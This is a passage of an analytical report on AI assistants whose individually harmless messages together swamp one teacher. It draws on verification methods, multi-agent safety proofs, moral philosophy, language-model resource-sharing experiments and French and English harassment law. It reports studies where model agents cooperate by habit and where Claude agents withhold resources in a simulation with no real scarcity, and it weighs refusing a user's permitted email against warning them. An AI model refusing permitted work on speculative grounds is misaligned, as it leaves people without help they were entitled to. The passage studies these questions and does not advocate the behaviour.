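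Who, if anyone, could issue permits depends on who controls the assistants. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three arrangements. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, so it could issue permits immediately. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules and would have to agree on an issuer. In open environments, there is no central authority. The teacher's case seems to fit this last category because the five providers have no agreement. However, the report concentrates on organisations' agents and does not directly analyse consumers' agents dealing with one another.

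### What a proof about one assistant covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that providers might use to prove mathematically that an assistant is safe. It has three components. A safety specification defines in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee is relative to the world model, so it may not hold where that model is wrong.

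They point out that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. A ban on sending a second email to a stranger who hasn't answered can be verified this way. "The teacher receives at most 50 emails today" is a claim about an outcome, so proving it requires a model of everyone else who might write to her.

If the world model assumes that at most 49 other people will write, the verifier can easily prove that one more email keeps the total within 50. All 3,000 assistants could have this proof, and every proof would be valid relative to its model. The teacher would still get 3,000 emails, because the model's assumption is false on the day of the wave.

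Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate that world models will sometimes be wrong, especially about people. One of their suggestions is to list a range of actions people might take and require the proof to hold for all of them. If the list includes 3,000 people writing at once, the proof rightly fails, because even an assistant that never sends anything can't stop the others from exceeding the limit of 50. One assistant could promise at most never to send the 51st email or any later one. If it can't see the count, it can keep this promise only by never sending any email.

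They also show how to allow for a model that is occasionally wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is provably safe under the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the model fails on one day in 1,000, when a wave hits the teacher. The probability of staying safe for a year is then guaranteed to be at least 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. Separate proofs for 3,000 assistants don't improve on this, because the model fails for all of them on the same day.

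Another suggestion is to check the model's assumptions while the system is running and switch to a safe backup when they fail. For example, a self-driving car can monitor whether it is still in the conditions it was designed for. An assistant on an open platform could similarly monitor the reply count, but an assistant sending email has no such count to monitor.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, objects that a sufficiently accurate world model is itself a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. The pile-on is a simple example. But the approach does put the assumption in writing, so anyone who reads that a proof depends on there being at most 49 other senders can ask who is ensuring that limit.

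Assume-guarantee reasoning, an older technique for verifying systems made of many parts, addresses exactly this. Its basic statement, as *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it, is

⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩

which means that component C guarantees G under assumption A. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent stays within the authorised limit.

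Suppose the contract for Amina's assistant is that if at most 49 others write to the teacher today (A), the teacher receives at most 50 emails (G). An assistant that sends one email satisfies this contract. On the day of the wave, A is false, so the contract requires nothing. All 3,000 assistants keep their contracts, and the teacher gets 3,000 emails.

To rule this out, the other assistants' guarantees have to make A true. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses circular contracts, in which each agent meets its own obligation and relies on all the others to meet theirs. If every assistant's obligation is to send at most one email, Amina's assistant can conclude only that at most 2,999 others will write. A limit of 49 others would follow only if there were no more than 50 assistants in all. With 3,000 assistants, the obligations have to be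 unequal, with 50 allowed to send one email each and 2,950 allowed to send none. The 50 allowances are permits again, and the method doesn't determine who should get them.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes applying such contracts to language-model agents as an open challenge because the agents' outputs aren't deterministic. This matters less for counting emails, because ordinary software between the model and the mail server can block a second email whatever the model writes, provided the assistant has no other way to send one. The teacher's unsolved problem is the assumption about other people's assistants.

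### Do safe assistants make a safe group?

Several works from 2026 prove or argue that agents can be safe individually but unsafe together. They cover different kinds of failure, and not all apply to a pile-on.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes each agent by its set of capabilities. If capabilities u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden capability f, an agent with only one of them is safe, but two agents with one each are unsafe together. Spera proves that a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods, but the central proof is a few lines long and easy to check. Spera also acknowledges that other fields have known about this kind of failure for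 decades.

The pile-on doesn't fit this framework well, because the failure Spera describes requires capabilities that combine into something new, and here the harm comes only from the number of emails. All 3,000 assistants have the same relevant capability, sending an email, so pooling their capabilities produces the same set that one assistant has. By this test, the crowd is as safe as one assistant. We could count each of the 3,000 emails as a separate capability, but then every group of 51 would be a minimal unsafe set, and there are about 10¹¹¹ such groups.

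Franco and Gershenson conclude that no list of approved agents can allow every safe pair without also allowing dangerous ones. They imagine senders that transmit a number and then stop, and receivers that do something dangerous only if they get their own trigger number. Each agent is safe alone. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that allowed both pairs would have to include all four agents. But it would then also allow sender 1 with receiver 1, which is dangerous.

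The same reasoning applies to the teacher. Any 50 of the assistants can safely write to her on the same day, so a list that allowed every safe group would have to include all 3,000, and would then also allow the wave. A stricter list could still protect her by leaving out some assistants that would have been harmless, as permits do.

Franco and Gershenson also distinguish between what a monitor can compute and what it can see. When one agent assembles a dangerous program from harmless pieces, its monitor has all the pieces but may be unable to work out what they do together. When several agents each handle a piece, each monitor sees only its own agent's piece. A monitor with access to every agent could put the pieces together, but the agents may belong to different parties. In the teacher's case, the only difficulty is seeing all 3,000 emails, since anyone who could see them would just have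 to count them.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) attributes group failures to the way agents are connected. It reports that a group's decision can change with the order in which its members contribute, and that early judgements spread whether or not they are correct. The assistants used by the people writing to the teacher never communicate with each other, so neither problem arises, but the teacher still receives too many messages.

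Großmann draws on several such experiments to argue that alignment "does not compose", but concedes that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. A critic could therefore attribute the bad results to flaws in those agents. That explanation doesn't apply to the teacher example, which stipulates that every assistant follows its rules perfectly. But the example is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often such waves occur.

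### When per-assistant rules are enough

The exact condition follows from the argument about public counts. Suppose that each assistant sends at most one message, that a lone sender's message must go through, and that nothing except the count tells an assistant whether others are writing. As before, k is the largest number of assistants that can decide before the first one's message shows up in the count. A per-assistant rule can then guarantee the ceiling if and only if

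k ≤ B

Suppose the limit is B messages in total, and up to k assistants can check the count before any of their messages are added to it. If k is at most B, the limit holds when each assistant sends only if the count is at most B − k. If k is greater than B, k assistants can all see a count of zero. A lone assistant would also see zero, so any rule that lets it send lets all k send, and the total exceeds B.

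When there is no count, as with email, k is the number of assistants that could write to the recipient that day. The condition can still hold in a small closed group. If the teacher's school has an internal messaging system with 40 members, and each may send her one message a day, she can receive at most 40 a day. If each may send two, she could receive 80, so the rule no longer guarantees a limit of 50. Her public email address has no comparable limit on who can write.

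If it is acceptable for some people to be blocked even when no one else is writing, fixed quotas for each assistant can guarantee any ceiling B, as long as the quotas add up to no more than B. If the ceiling only has to hold on average, each assistant can decide at random whether to send, provided that someone knows roughly how many people will want to write.

All of this assumes that every sender uses an assistant that follows the rule. Some people will write their own emails, and others will modify their assistants to ignore it. If 20 such emails reach the teacher in a day, the other assistants can send only 30 more without exceeding her limit of 50, but they cannot detect that the 20 were sent.

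## Should an assistant take other people's messages into account?

Amina's assistant cannot see the other 2,999 emails, but it can consider that other people may be writing. Whether it should do so depends partly on how to judge acts that each do no noticeable harm but together do serious harm, an old problem in moral philosophy.

### Can a message be wrong if it makes no noticeable difference?

The best-known example is the Harmless Torturers, from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch on his victim's instrument a thousand times, until the pain is severe. Later, each instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. The victims suffer as much as before, but, as the New Statesman explains, no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

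Parfit (1984) argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if its own effect is negligible.

The delay to the teacher's other mail works much as the torture does, although she certainly notices the 30 seconds an email takes to read. In the earlier example, she reads 50 emails a day in order of arrival, and the 3,000 objections hold up 750 ordinary emails. A single objection delays each of those 750 by a fiftieth of a day, or about 29 minutes. No parent would notice a reply that came half an hour late, but together the objections delay the average parent's reply by a month.

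If Parfit is right about sets, all 3,000 emails may be wrong, including the first. The next question is what puts an email in the set. Petersson sees two main possibilities, that the acts are related to one another or that they share some causal relation to the harm. The teacher's correspondents have no connection with one another, so their emails would not form a set under the first test, which would cover only an organised campaign. Under the second test, all the emails belong to the set because each takes a place in the same queue.

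Parfit himself gave up the argument in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. He instead defended act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own consequences. Shrader-Frechette (1987) had already argued that probabilistic risk assessment deals better with tiny effects on large numbers of people.

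### The chance of doing harm

Kagan (2011) tries to show that consequences are enough. Suppose that a shop orders chickens in batches of N. Most customers who buy one don't affect the order, but one in N triggers a new batch. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, summarises the arithmetic:

(1/N) × N = 1

On average, then, buying one chicken causes one chicken's death. Kagan extends the argument to gradual harms such as the torture. He argues that some turn of the switch must make a difference to the victim, who would otherwise be no worse off after the last turn than at the start.

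*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) makes the general point that many tiny differences and a few large ones have much the same expected value. The teacher's inbox fits this quite well. Suppose she reads her 50 emails in one sitting each evening. For 60 evenings she reads only objections, and over the next 15 she reads the 750 ordinary emails. One extra objection pushes one email from each evening to the next, so it delays 15 ordinary emails by a day and the rest not at all. If she read steadily through the day, it would instead delay all 750 by 29 minutes, which also adds up to 15 email-days.

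By this calculation, Amina's email does harm on the day of the wave, and she couldn't excuse it by saying that one more makes no difference. But the calculation assumes that the teacher keeps reading in order and doesn't delete the objections in bulk.

In a reply to Kagan published the same year, the philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that every collective harm contains a step that makes things worse. Pain might go from mild to severe without any one step making it severe, just as no single grain turns sand into a heap. The teacher's distress could grow in the same way, though the delay to her mail doesn't. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she is also sceptical of resting so much on a tiny chance of a large effect, or on a chance of a tiny one. Here she draws on the philosopher Mark Budolfson, who developed his case against Kagan's approach in *The inefficacy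 objection to consequentialism* (2018). A shopper may know enough about the slack in a supply chain to be confident that her purchase is nowhere near a threshold, and then the average effect of a purchase is a poor guide to the effect of hers.

Budolfson's objection is the more serious one for an assistant. Suppose the only harm is that the teacher loses control of her inbox, which happens at the 51st email. Chicken orders happen repeatedly, but this threshold is crossed only once, and Amina's email crosses it only if exactly 50 others arrive. If two million people have seen the post, her assistant might reasonably conclude that the number will be far from 50. An assistant guided by expected harm would then hold back when about 50 others are writing but go ahead when 3,000 are, which is perverse.

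*When is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) accepts part of this. If everyone else is certain to cause the harm anyway, holding back is pointless and the others are at fault. The harm counts against the theory only when the people who together cause it are all following the theory correctly. That would happen here, because each of the 3,000 assistants could reason that the other 2,999 will cause the harm anyway.

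### What if everyone felt free to write?

Universalization avoids this problem by judging an act by what would happen if everyone in the same position felt free to do it. Not everyone who feels free to do something will do it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone already feels free to become one and most people don't want to.

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether people reason this way. They studied threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it and harmful if many do. Let nᵢ be the number of interested parties, meaning those who would act if they felt free to, and let U(n) be everyone's total welfare when n people act. Their model gives the probability that someone judges the act acceptable:

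P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

The constant τ sets how strongly welfare affects the judgement, and β sets which way people lean when the two outcomes are about equal. If people would be much worse off when everyone is free to act than when everyone refrains, the probability falls towards zero.

In one study, 608 participants read about 20 holidaymakers fishing in a lake. A new hook catches far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, there is no damage, but if more than seven do, they wipe out the fish. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. When the others had no interest in it, 76% of participants found his plan acceptable. When all 19 wanted the hook but had held back to protect the lake, 44% found his plan acceptable, although his effect on the fish was the same. In a second study, with 250 participants, 51% approved when there was a threshold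 and 93% when there wasn't.

Many participants reasoned in other ways. A further study asked the same people about John's plan with several different numbers of interested parties (nᵢ). Of these people, 55% always found the plan acceptable and 18% never did. Only 27% changed their answers, mostly where nᵢ passed the threshold. A provider that built universalization into its assistants would therefore adopt a standard that many people don't apply, even in the cases that suit it best.

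Under this test, emailing the teacher is wrong when 3,000 people want to and acceptable when 20 do. That is more sensible than the advice based on expected harm. But John was taking advantage of the holidaymakers' restraint, whereas nobody in the teacher's case is holding back. Participants might have been more lenient with John if everyone else had already been using the hook.

The answer also depends on which rule we universalize. Levine and colleagues raise this difficulty with the example of John, who uses the hook on 17 July. The rule could be that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may, or that everybody may on 17 July. Similarly, if the rule is that anyone who disagrees with the teacher may email her, 3,000 people qualify. If the rule is that only her pupils' parents may, perhaps 50 people qualify, and they are unlikely to all write on the same day. An assistant could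 therefore justify either sending or refusing the same email, depending on how it describes the email.

It is also hard to imagine everyone's behaviour at once, because people react to what they expect others to do. *How do People Universalize?* uses the example of jumping a queue to compare simplified ways people might do it. An assistant would need a simplification too, and would first have to guess nᵢ.

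### Language models sharing a resource

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave language models a problem much like John's. Five copies of one model fished a lake that held up to 100 tons. They chose their catches privately, saw what the others had taken and then talked. The remaining fish doubled each month, up to the limit, so the group could take 50 tons a month indefinitely. A run succeeded if the fish lasted 12 months. The experiment also included versions with a pasture and a polluted river, which used the same mathematics.

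Most of the 15 models failed. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3% of runs. Piatti and colleagues then tried what they call universalization, adding a sentence to each agent's memory that warned the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months. But the sentence also gave the agents the safe catch, so they may have benefited more from the number than from the moral idea. Amina's assistant has no such number, because nobody tells it that the teacher can handle 50 emails.

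*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), a small reproduction using only the lake, found that the same sentence increased GPT-4o-mini's survival from one month to the full 12. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months without it. The weaker models often ruined the lake in the first month, before they could talk. A wave of emails is similar to that first month because the assistants each act once, in private, without conferring.

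These models are old now, and newer ones have a different weakness. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five production models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and gives the group zero, two or four units in each of ten rounds. If the group has collected less than 120 units by the end, there is a probability p that all the players lose whatever they kept. Contributing an equal share makes sense for the group when p is above one half, but any contribution is wasted when p is zero.

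Four of the models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. Several correctly identified which strategy earned more but kept contributing the same amount. They cooperated mostly out of habit. An assistant with a similar habit might send every civil email, or refuse every one that looked like part of a crowd, however many people were really writing.

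*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) gives a reason to suspect the second error. Its agents read that overuse would destroy a shared stock, but in the simulation the stock could not collapse and agents received everything they requested. Claude agents still took as little as possible and became insolvent as a result. The paper describes this evidence as suggestive, not as a test. If assistants respond similarly to the mere mention of a pile-on, they may withhold emails from a teacher who is getting only three a day.

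### When copies of one model decide

The question "what if everyone did that?" is much less hypothetical for an assistant than for a person. The largest provider in the example handles 1,200 of the emails. If its assistants all run the same model with the same instructions, they will probably treat the other 1,199 similar requests the way they treat Amina's.

Amina decides whether to send one email, which takes 30 seconds to read, while the developer who trains the model to send or refuse such emails decides about 1,200, which take ten hours to read. If the model refused them all, the total delay to the teacher's ordinary mail would fall from 22,500 email-days to 8,100, a cut of 64%. Amina can say that the others will write whatever she does, but the developer can't say that about its own model's emails.

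It is less clear whether a single copy should reason as though it chose for all of them. Its refusal doesn't cause the others to refuse, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters. The developer's position is simpler, because training does affect every copy. We can therefore treat the model's behaviour as a policy and ask which policy would be best across everyone who might make the request.

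Copies also lack the variety of a human crowd. People shown the story about John split roughly in half. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 12 models on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People cooperate in 20% to 50% of cases, according to the studies it cites, but every model either cooperated far more often or never cooperated. If assistants behave that way about emails, the teacher might receive all 1,200 from one provider's assistants and none from another's.

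Copies of a model do not always agree, because users word their requests differently, assistants may remember different things about their users, and most models' output is partly random. The copies also have no control over other providers' assistants. If the largest provider's assistants all refused, 1,800 emails would still arrive, 36 times what the teacher can handle. Huynh and colleagues add that success among copies of one model is not evidence that the model adapts, since copies following a fixed rule can look just like copies that respond to the stakes. In their mixed groups, one agent that held back its payment in the last round could make an otherwise successful group fail.

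In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be helpful to the people it works for "as well as to society", which gives Claude a reason to consider the teacher as well as Amina. But this general duty doesn't settle what to do with Amina's email, because an email that is harmless on its own becomes harmful when it arrives with many others.

### Guessing how many others will ask

The best policy depends on how often such requests come from a wave. Waves may be rare for any one recipient and still produce many of the requests that assistants see. If there were 10,000 requests from people each writing to some stranger alone for every wave of 3,000, about 23% of requests would belong to a wave. A model that refused them all would spare one teacher and block 10,000 harmless emails, while a model that sent them all would let those emails through along with the 3,000 to the teacher.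 If nothing distinguishes the two kinds of request, as the indistinguishability argument assumes, better moral reasoning would not help a model stop the wave without also blocking harmless emails.

Sometimes the request contains a clue, such as a template with a gap for the user's name, or a post that gives the teacher's address and urges everyone to write by Friday. Amina's assistant can notice either one without information from other users.

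Suppose a campaign organises the wave, and such signs appear in 60% of its 3,000 requests and in 2% of the 10,000 lone ones. The assistants would then flag 1,800 requests from the wave and 200 others, so nine out of ten flags would be correct. If the assistants refused every flagged request, the teacher would still get 1,200 emails, 24 times her limit, and they would also turn away 200 people who were writing alone. In the original example, where nobody organises anything, far fewer requests would contain a sign.

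These numbers are a reason to warn the user rather than refuse. The assistant could say that the text looks like part of a campaign and that the teacher may be getting many similar emails. It shouldn't claim to know that she is, because a template shows only that someone wanted many people to write. Amina may not have realised others were writing, and she might decide her email is no longer worth sending.

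The assistant could also suggest that Amina wait a few weeks or write to the school, which has staff to deal with complaints. She could also sign a joint letter. Apart from the names, a letter with 3,000 signatures takes the teacher about as long to read as a letter with one.

This approach seems to be untested. Some users would ignore the warning, and those who wanted to hurt the teacher might welcome it. Organisers would also learn to avoid the signs, for instance by asking supporters to describe their objection in their own words and let their assistants write the rest. Still, if an assistant mistakes a lone sender for part of a pile-on, a warning delays her by only a few seconds, while a refusal leaves her without the email.

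### When other people spoke first

Suppose one of the 3,000 is a father whose daughter failed the teacher's class because the teacher lost her work. He has never seen the viral post, and he has a better reason to write than almost anyone else that day. An assistant that went only by the number of complaints, or refused any complaint about a teacher in the news, would turn him away because strangers had complained about something else.

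If assistants send only the first 50 emails, those emails will come from whoever saw the post first and reacted fastest. Those people aren't likely to have the strongest grievances. The father may spend a week deciding whether to complain, and by then his assistant might treat his email as part of a pile-on.

People could also use such a rule to silence criticism. A company that expected complaints about a faulty product could circulate a template attacking itself. Even if the company sent no messages, assistants could take the template as a sign of a campaign and discourage real customers from writing.

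An assistant can avoid some of this by looking at what the user has to say. The father's email contains a fact only he can supply and asks for something only the teacher can do. Amina's repeats an objection the teacher will have read many times by the end of the first evening. An assistant could reasonably send the father's email and suggest that Amina sign a joint letter instead. But users would soon learn which reasons work, and an assistant usually can't check whether someone has a daughter in the class.

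Refusal may also achieve little. Amina can write her own email in a few minutes, and someone annoyed at being refused may write a ruder one. The teacher will get fewer emails if enough people give up, but those people will tend to be the ones who cared least or who find writing hardest. The father might be among them if he relies on his assistant because he doesn't write English well.

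## How does the law treat people who each send one message?

If the assistants send the emails anyway, the law may not help the teacher. A harassment charge usually requires proof that one person acted repeatedly, and each of the 3,000 people wrote to her only once. In 2018 France changed its law so that courts can convict someone for a single message in a pile-on if that person was acting with others or knew about their messages. The Law Commission considered a similar offence for England and Wales but decided against it.

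### Why one message usually isn't harassment

The Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which applies in England and Wales, makes it a crime to harass someone through a "course of conduct", and a single act isn't enough. Requiring repetition makes sense because it separates people who won't leave someone alone from people who were unpleasant once, and because a person who keeps writing has usually had a chance to learn that the messages are unwelcome. The rule that bars each assistant from sending a second email to a stranger who hasn't answered follows the same reasoning. Both can miss the harm done when many people each send one message.

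A recent French judgment strictly applied the requirement that school harassment involve repeated acts. Prosecutors had charged a first-year economics student in Paris who set up an Instagram group for her course. In June 2026, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris convicted her of harassing only the student who had been excluded twice (*17ème chambre correctionnelle*, 2026). A single exclusion did not meet the requirement, regardless of its effect on the person excluded.

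### The French offence of 2018

France's general harassment offence also starts from repetition. *Article 222-33-2-2* of the Code pénal covers repeated words or conduct that have the aim or effect of making someone's living conditions worse, to the point of damaging their physical or mental health. In August 2018 Parliament added two situations in which a group can commit the offence:

- Several people target the same victim in concert, or at the instigation of one of them, even though none of them acted repeatedly.
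- Several people target the same victim one after another, without any concert, but know that their words or conduct form part of a repetition.

The maximum penalty for online harassment is two years in prison and a fine of €30,000, twice the maximum for the basic offence. It rises to three years and €45,000 with a second aggravating circumstance, such as a victim under 15.

The two situations come from *Amendement n° CL198* (Louis, 2018), which Louis proposed as rapporteur for the bill. She distinguished "express" concert, where people agree to act together, from "tacit" concert. Tacit concert included acting at someone's instigation, or adding to a series of messages while knowing that the victim would experience them as repetition. Calling this "concert" stretches the word, since these people may never have communicated, and the final text states that no concert is needed.

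In the Law Commission's example of the MP, Oscar and the forum users he urged on would fall under the first situation in French law. Naomi, who saw the abuse and added to it, would fall under the second. The teacher's correspondents fit neither, because nobody organised them and none of them knew about the others. Under French law, then, a message in an uncoordinated pile-on belongs to the harmful set if its sender knew about the rest.

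### How a court decides that a sender knew

The leading case concerns Mila, a French teenager who received many insults and threats after posting videos in which she criticised Islam. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) counted hundreds of hateful messages on 15 November 2020 alone. The trial court convicted one man of harassment for a single death threat; it wasn't satisfied that he had written the other posts attributed to him. Another man had posted a crude sexual remark about her. The trial court gave the two men suspended sentences of six and four months. When they appealed, the appeal court increased them to two years and one year, still suspended.

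The second man took his case to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal matters. He argued that judges should have to identify and date the messages he had known about when he posted his own, and check that those messages could themselves amount to harassment. He also said he believed Mila hadn't read his post, which none of his followers had shared.

The Cour de cassation rejected both arguments on 29 May 2024, in *Pourvoi n° 23-80.806* (2024). Judges must establish that the defendant personally took part in repeated words or conduct by several people, that these had the required aim or effect, and that he knew his act was part of a repetition. They don't have to identify, date and classify everyone else's messages, or check that the victim read the defendant's own.

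This makes the offence practical to prosecute, because Mila received thousands of messages in the two days around his post, and a court that had to classify each one might never finish. But a defendant can then be convicted of joining a wave of messages that the court describes only in general terms, so the verdict depends heavily on how judges infer what he knew.

In this case they relied on three facts. He had put a hashtag in front of Mila's name, which they took to show that he knew he was joining a discussion and wanted more people to see his post. He admitted that he knew she was a trending topic on Twitter. And he was reacting to views she had expressed on television months earlier, so they reasoned that he couldn't claim to be unaware of the hatred directed at her. The last two inferences are weaker than the first, because a name can trend when people are defending the person, and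 someone can follow a controversy without seeing the abuse. Still, the three facts together make it hard to believe that he thought he was acting alone.

The judges also attributed the effects of the whole wave to him, though one crude tweet probably wouldn't have caused them all. Mila had left school, become isolated and needed police protection, and a medical certificate confirmed the damage to her health. The appeal court had therefore ordered the two men to pay her €10,000 jointly, but the Cour de cassation quashed this award against him because she had claimed separately from each man, seeking €5,000 from him. Because it did so on procedural grounds, it remains unsettled whether one participant can be made to pay for harm that thousands of people caused.

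### How many senders are convicted

In July 2021 the trial court convicted 11 people of harassing or threatening Mila. The Associated Press, in *France*, reported that 13 had been charged. Three later cases produced another 43 convictions:

- In March 2024 a Paris court sentenced 28 people for harassing Magali Berdah, an influencer agent whom a rapper had campaigned against. The Local's *French court jails participants in online 'mob'* (2024) called it the country's largest cyberbullying case. The sentences ranged from four to 18 months, partly suspended. The court found that each defendant knew about the abuse and "made a conscious choice to join in with it".
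- In January 2026 a Paris court convicted ten people of cyberbullying Brigitte Macron, the president's wife, with false claims about her gender and sexuality. According to Corbet (2026), in *Paris court finds 10 guilty of cyberbullying French first lady Brigitte Macron*, eight received suspended sentences of four to eight months and one was sentenced to six months in prison. Several of the ten had passed on other people's posts, as Imaz Press reported in *Cyberharcèlement de Brigitte Macron* (2026).
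- In March 2026 a Paris court convicted five people and acquitted a sixth over a pile-on in 2022 against Sophie Djigo, a philosophy teacher who had planned a school trip to meet volunteers working with migrants in Calais.

The Djigo case is the closest of these to the fictional teacher's. In deciding what to punish, the court distinguished between expressing an opinion and using violent or threatening language, according to Entrevue's *Paris : des peines de prison avec sursis pour le cyberharcèlement*. Some of those convicted had threatened to kill Djigo. The abuse forced the school to cancel the trip, and she needed police protection.

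The people who first drew attention to her have so far avoided liability. Djigo sued far-right political figures for defamation and lost, because the court considered their statements hurtful but part of a debate of public interest. Le Média's *Sophie Djigo*, an opinion piece by teachers and researchers who support her, objects that the court punished a few anonymous followers and left the opinion leaders unpunished. The defamation case didn't test whether the political figures had instigated harassment under the 2018 law. Publicly criticising a teacher is different from asking people to write to her, even if the critic can guess that some will.

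In September 2023, four members of the French parliament complained that millions of messages in the cases of Mila, Berdah and the singer Eddy de Pretto had led to barely more than ten convictions (Balanant, Esquenet-Goxes and colleagues, 2023, *Amendement n° CS762*). The complaint is loosely worded, since the courts described thousands of messages in Mila's case, not millions, although those covered only two days. The 28 convictions in the Berdah case came six months after the complaint. But the basic point holds, because even a trial with 28 defendants would reach fewer than 1% of the teacher's 3,000 correspondents.

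A few convictions may still deter others, and these have been widely reported. But more than three and a half years passed between the message about Mila and the final ruling on whether its author was guilty, and more than three years between the pile-on against Djigo and the verdict. Criminal law can punish some participants afterwards, but it can't limit the number of messages during a pile-on.

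### England and Wales: helping others to harass

English law can count several people's acts together only if one person helped or encouraged the others. Under section 7(3A) of the 1997 Act, if one person has "aided, abetted, counselled or procured" another's conduct, a court treats that conduct as the helper's own. It judges the helper's knowledge and purpose by what the helper contemplated, or could reasonably have foreseen, when giving the help.

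The Law Commission gives the example of someone who sends a harassing message and then helps three other people draft theirs. Each of the three has sent only one message, but the helper is responsible for all four, which make up a course of conduct. In *Hourani v Thompson* (2017), a civil case about an orchestrated campaign, a defendant argued that a single act couldn't be a course of conduct. The judge rejected this because the defendant was also responsible for what the others had done.

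Oscar would therefore probably be guilty. The Commission concluded that this would be so even if he never wrote to the MP himself, because his post urged others to do so. But prosecutors seem to use section 7(3A) rarely, if ever, which the Commission attributed to its complicated wording and the relatively low level of the offence.

Section 7(3A) wouldn't cover Naomi's comment, because she joined in without helping or encouraging anyone. The comment is so abusive that she would probably be guilty of a separate communications offence, which doesn't require repetition. Mohammed's tweet wouldn't be an offence. He may have realised that criticism would add to the MP's distress, but he didn't mean to harm her and was contributing to a political debate.

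In England, the liability of a sender who hasn't coordinated with others depends mainly on the message, while in France it also depends on what the sender knew about other people's messages. Naomi would probably be guilty in both countries, but the difference matters for someone whose message is unpleasant though not criminal in itself.

### Why the Law Commission rejected a specific offence

The Commission considered making it an offence to send one abusive message, not bad enough to be a crime on its own, while knowing that others were sending similar abuse and that another message might make the harm worse. It decided against this in 2021.

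One reason was that proof would be difficult. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, told the Commission that it might be hard to show that a sender knew about other people's messages, and expensive to investigate so many senders. The think tank Demos added that people often post quickly, without looking at the context, and may not realise they are joining a pile-on.

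Demos also described how a hashtag's meaning can change. In June 2020, fans of Korean pop music flooded #whitelivesmatter, which had begun in a far-right community, with support for the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so their posts carried the same hashtag as those of the people they opposed. This is a problem for the kind of inference that the French judges drew from the hashtag in Mila's case, though they also had the content of the message and the other evidence.

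The Alan Turing Institute thought it unfair to blame individuals, some of them unwitting, for what other people had done. The proposed offence required knowledge, so it would have excluded unwitting participants, but Kingsley Napley, a law firm, worried that the police might still investigate people who hadn't realised in time that a pile-on was under way. Other respondents objected on free-speech grounds or asked how many messages would make a pile-on.

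Tsachi Keren-Paz, the law professor who called pile-on abuse additive, wanted to include senders who ought to have known about the other messages as well. His argument follows naturally if each message adds to the harm. His proposal would also make proof easier, because a prosecutor could point to what was visible instead of what the sender had noticed. But it would make it harder to separate careless from criminal behaviour, and most of the objections were about that distinction.

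The Law Commission preferred to rely on platforms, regulation and a general offence with no special rule for groups. It recommended making it a crime to send a message likely to cause at least serious distress to someone likely to see it, if the sender intended to cause such distress and had no reasonable excuse. A court would consider the context, including any pile-on, when deciding whether serious distress was likely. The pile-on could also justify a heavier sentence.

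Parliament did not adopt this general offence in the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act created narrower offences, including sending threatening messages and sending knowingly false ones, and kept the older offence of sending grossly offensive messages over a public network. None of these would apply to a civil, truthful email about homework. The general offence wouldn't have applied either, because Amina doesn't intend to distress the teacher.

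### Whose knowledge counts when an assistant writes?

Legislators drafted the French offence and section 7(3A) before people had AI assistants that could send messages for them, and none of the cases above involved one. How a court would apply these tests to an assistant is therefore unsettled.

A court can convict a person or a company but not a piece of software, so the relevant knowledge has to belong to the user or the provider. Suppose Amina's assistant looks up the teacher's address and finds a news story reporting that the teacher has received 2,000 emails since the morning. It sends Amina's email without telling her about the story. Amina doesn't know about the other emails, and the French offence requires participants to know about the repetition. A court could treat Amina as knowing what her assistant found, but that would be a harsh basis for convicting her.

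The evidence that French judges used in Mila's case would also be weaker. If an assistant adds a popular hashtag to a post on its own initiative, the hashtag doesn't show that the user meant to join a discussion. A prosecutor would need to know whether the user saw the draft, which the assistant's records might show. The records could also help the defence, for example by showing that the user asked for a private message and never looked at the public thread.

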